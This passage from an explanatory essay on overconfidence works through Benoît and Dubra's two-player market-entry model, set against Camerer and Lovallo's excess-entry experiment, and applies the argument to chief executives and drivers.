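Whether overconfidence is real or only apparent can matter financially, for example when people decide whether to start a business. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo tested whether overconfidence leads people to start too many businesses. Participants chose whether to enter a market that rewarded only a limited number of entrants. In some rounds a random draw ranked the entrants. In others, participants saw sample questions before deciding, and a test of skill or trivia ranked those who entered. More people entered when skill decided the ranking, which Camerer and Lovallo took as a sign of overconfidence.

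Benoît and Dubra analyze a version with two players. A player who stays out gets 0, and a player who enters alone earns 1. If both enter, the higher-ranked player earns 1 and the other loses 3.

Suppose first that the ranking is random. If each player enters half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy. A player who enters has a 1/4 chance of meeting a rival and ranking lower, so the expected profit is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0. On average, one player enters.

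Now suppose that a trivia test decides the ranking, and that each player first tries a sample question. The better player always answers it correctly, and the worse player does so half the time. As with the two firms that each passed a test, a player who gets it right is two-thirds sure of being the better one. In equilibrium, players who get it right enter three-quarters of the time, and players who get it wrong stay out. An entrant loses 3 only if she is the worse player and her rival also enters, which happens with probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Her expected profit is again 0.

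Finally, suppose that each player is 75% sure of being the better one, whatever the evidence. This is just enough to make entering worthwhile even if the rival is certain to enter, so both always enter, and one earns 1 while the other loses 3.

| Players | Chance that each enters | Average number who enter | Average profit per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking by skill, Bayesian players | 56% | 1.125 | 0 |
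| Ranking by skill, truly overconfident players | 100% | 2 | −1 |

More players enter in the second case than in the first, as in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, but nobody has made a mistake. So extra entry can't show true overconfidence, though losses can. Benoît and Dubra point out that Camerer and Lovallo's participants lost money on average only in sessions that recruited people by telling them beforehand that skill would matter.

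Failure rates are no better a guide than the number of entrants. In both Bayesian cases a quarter of entrants lose money, and a much higher failure rate could also be rational. If success paid nine times what failure cost, entrants would break even on average if 90% of them failed.

Profits are not a perfect test either. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people enter because they like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, not because they are overconfident. Such people might accept a loss on average without misjudging their skill. Cautious people might break even despite overrating themselves, because they enter only when they expect a good return.

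### Managers and drivers

Benoît and Dubra criticize Malmendier and Tate (2005) on these grounds. That influential finance paper cites the better-than-average effect to justify a model in which chief executives overestimate the returns on their projects. But executives who are only apparently overconfident would estimate those returns correctly on average, even if most of them ranked themselves above the median executive. If Malmendier and Tate had no other evidence, their assumption would be unfounded.

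The survey *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a finding that chief executives of large American companies hold their stock options for too long because they overestimate their ability to raise the share price. An executive with good private information might also hold on, but then waiting should pay off on average. The survey also mentions truck drivers whose overestimates persist. Comparing what people expected with what happened can reveal a bias that self-rankings can't. Anyone modeling biased managers should use such comparisons to set the size of the bias.

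Svenson doubted that people who think they are safer than other drivers would pay much attention to general safety advice. If he was right, governments would have a reason to impose speed limits and require seat belts rather than only inform drivers of the risks. Benoît and Dubra answer with their three-skill example, in which the 60% of drivers who rank themselves above the median still think there is a 4/9 chance that they are not. These drivers therefore have no reason to ignore general advice.

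These drivers also judge their risk of causing an accident correctly. They put it at 2/9, or about 22%, for the next period, and 22% of them will cause one. If they were all certain of having high skill, they would put it at zero and take no care. Both kinds of driver would give the same answer if asked whether they are better than the median driver. To tell them apart, a government would have to ask drivers for their own chance of an accident and compare the answers with their later records.
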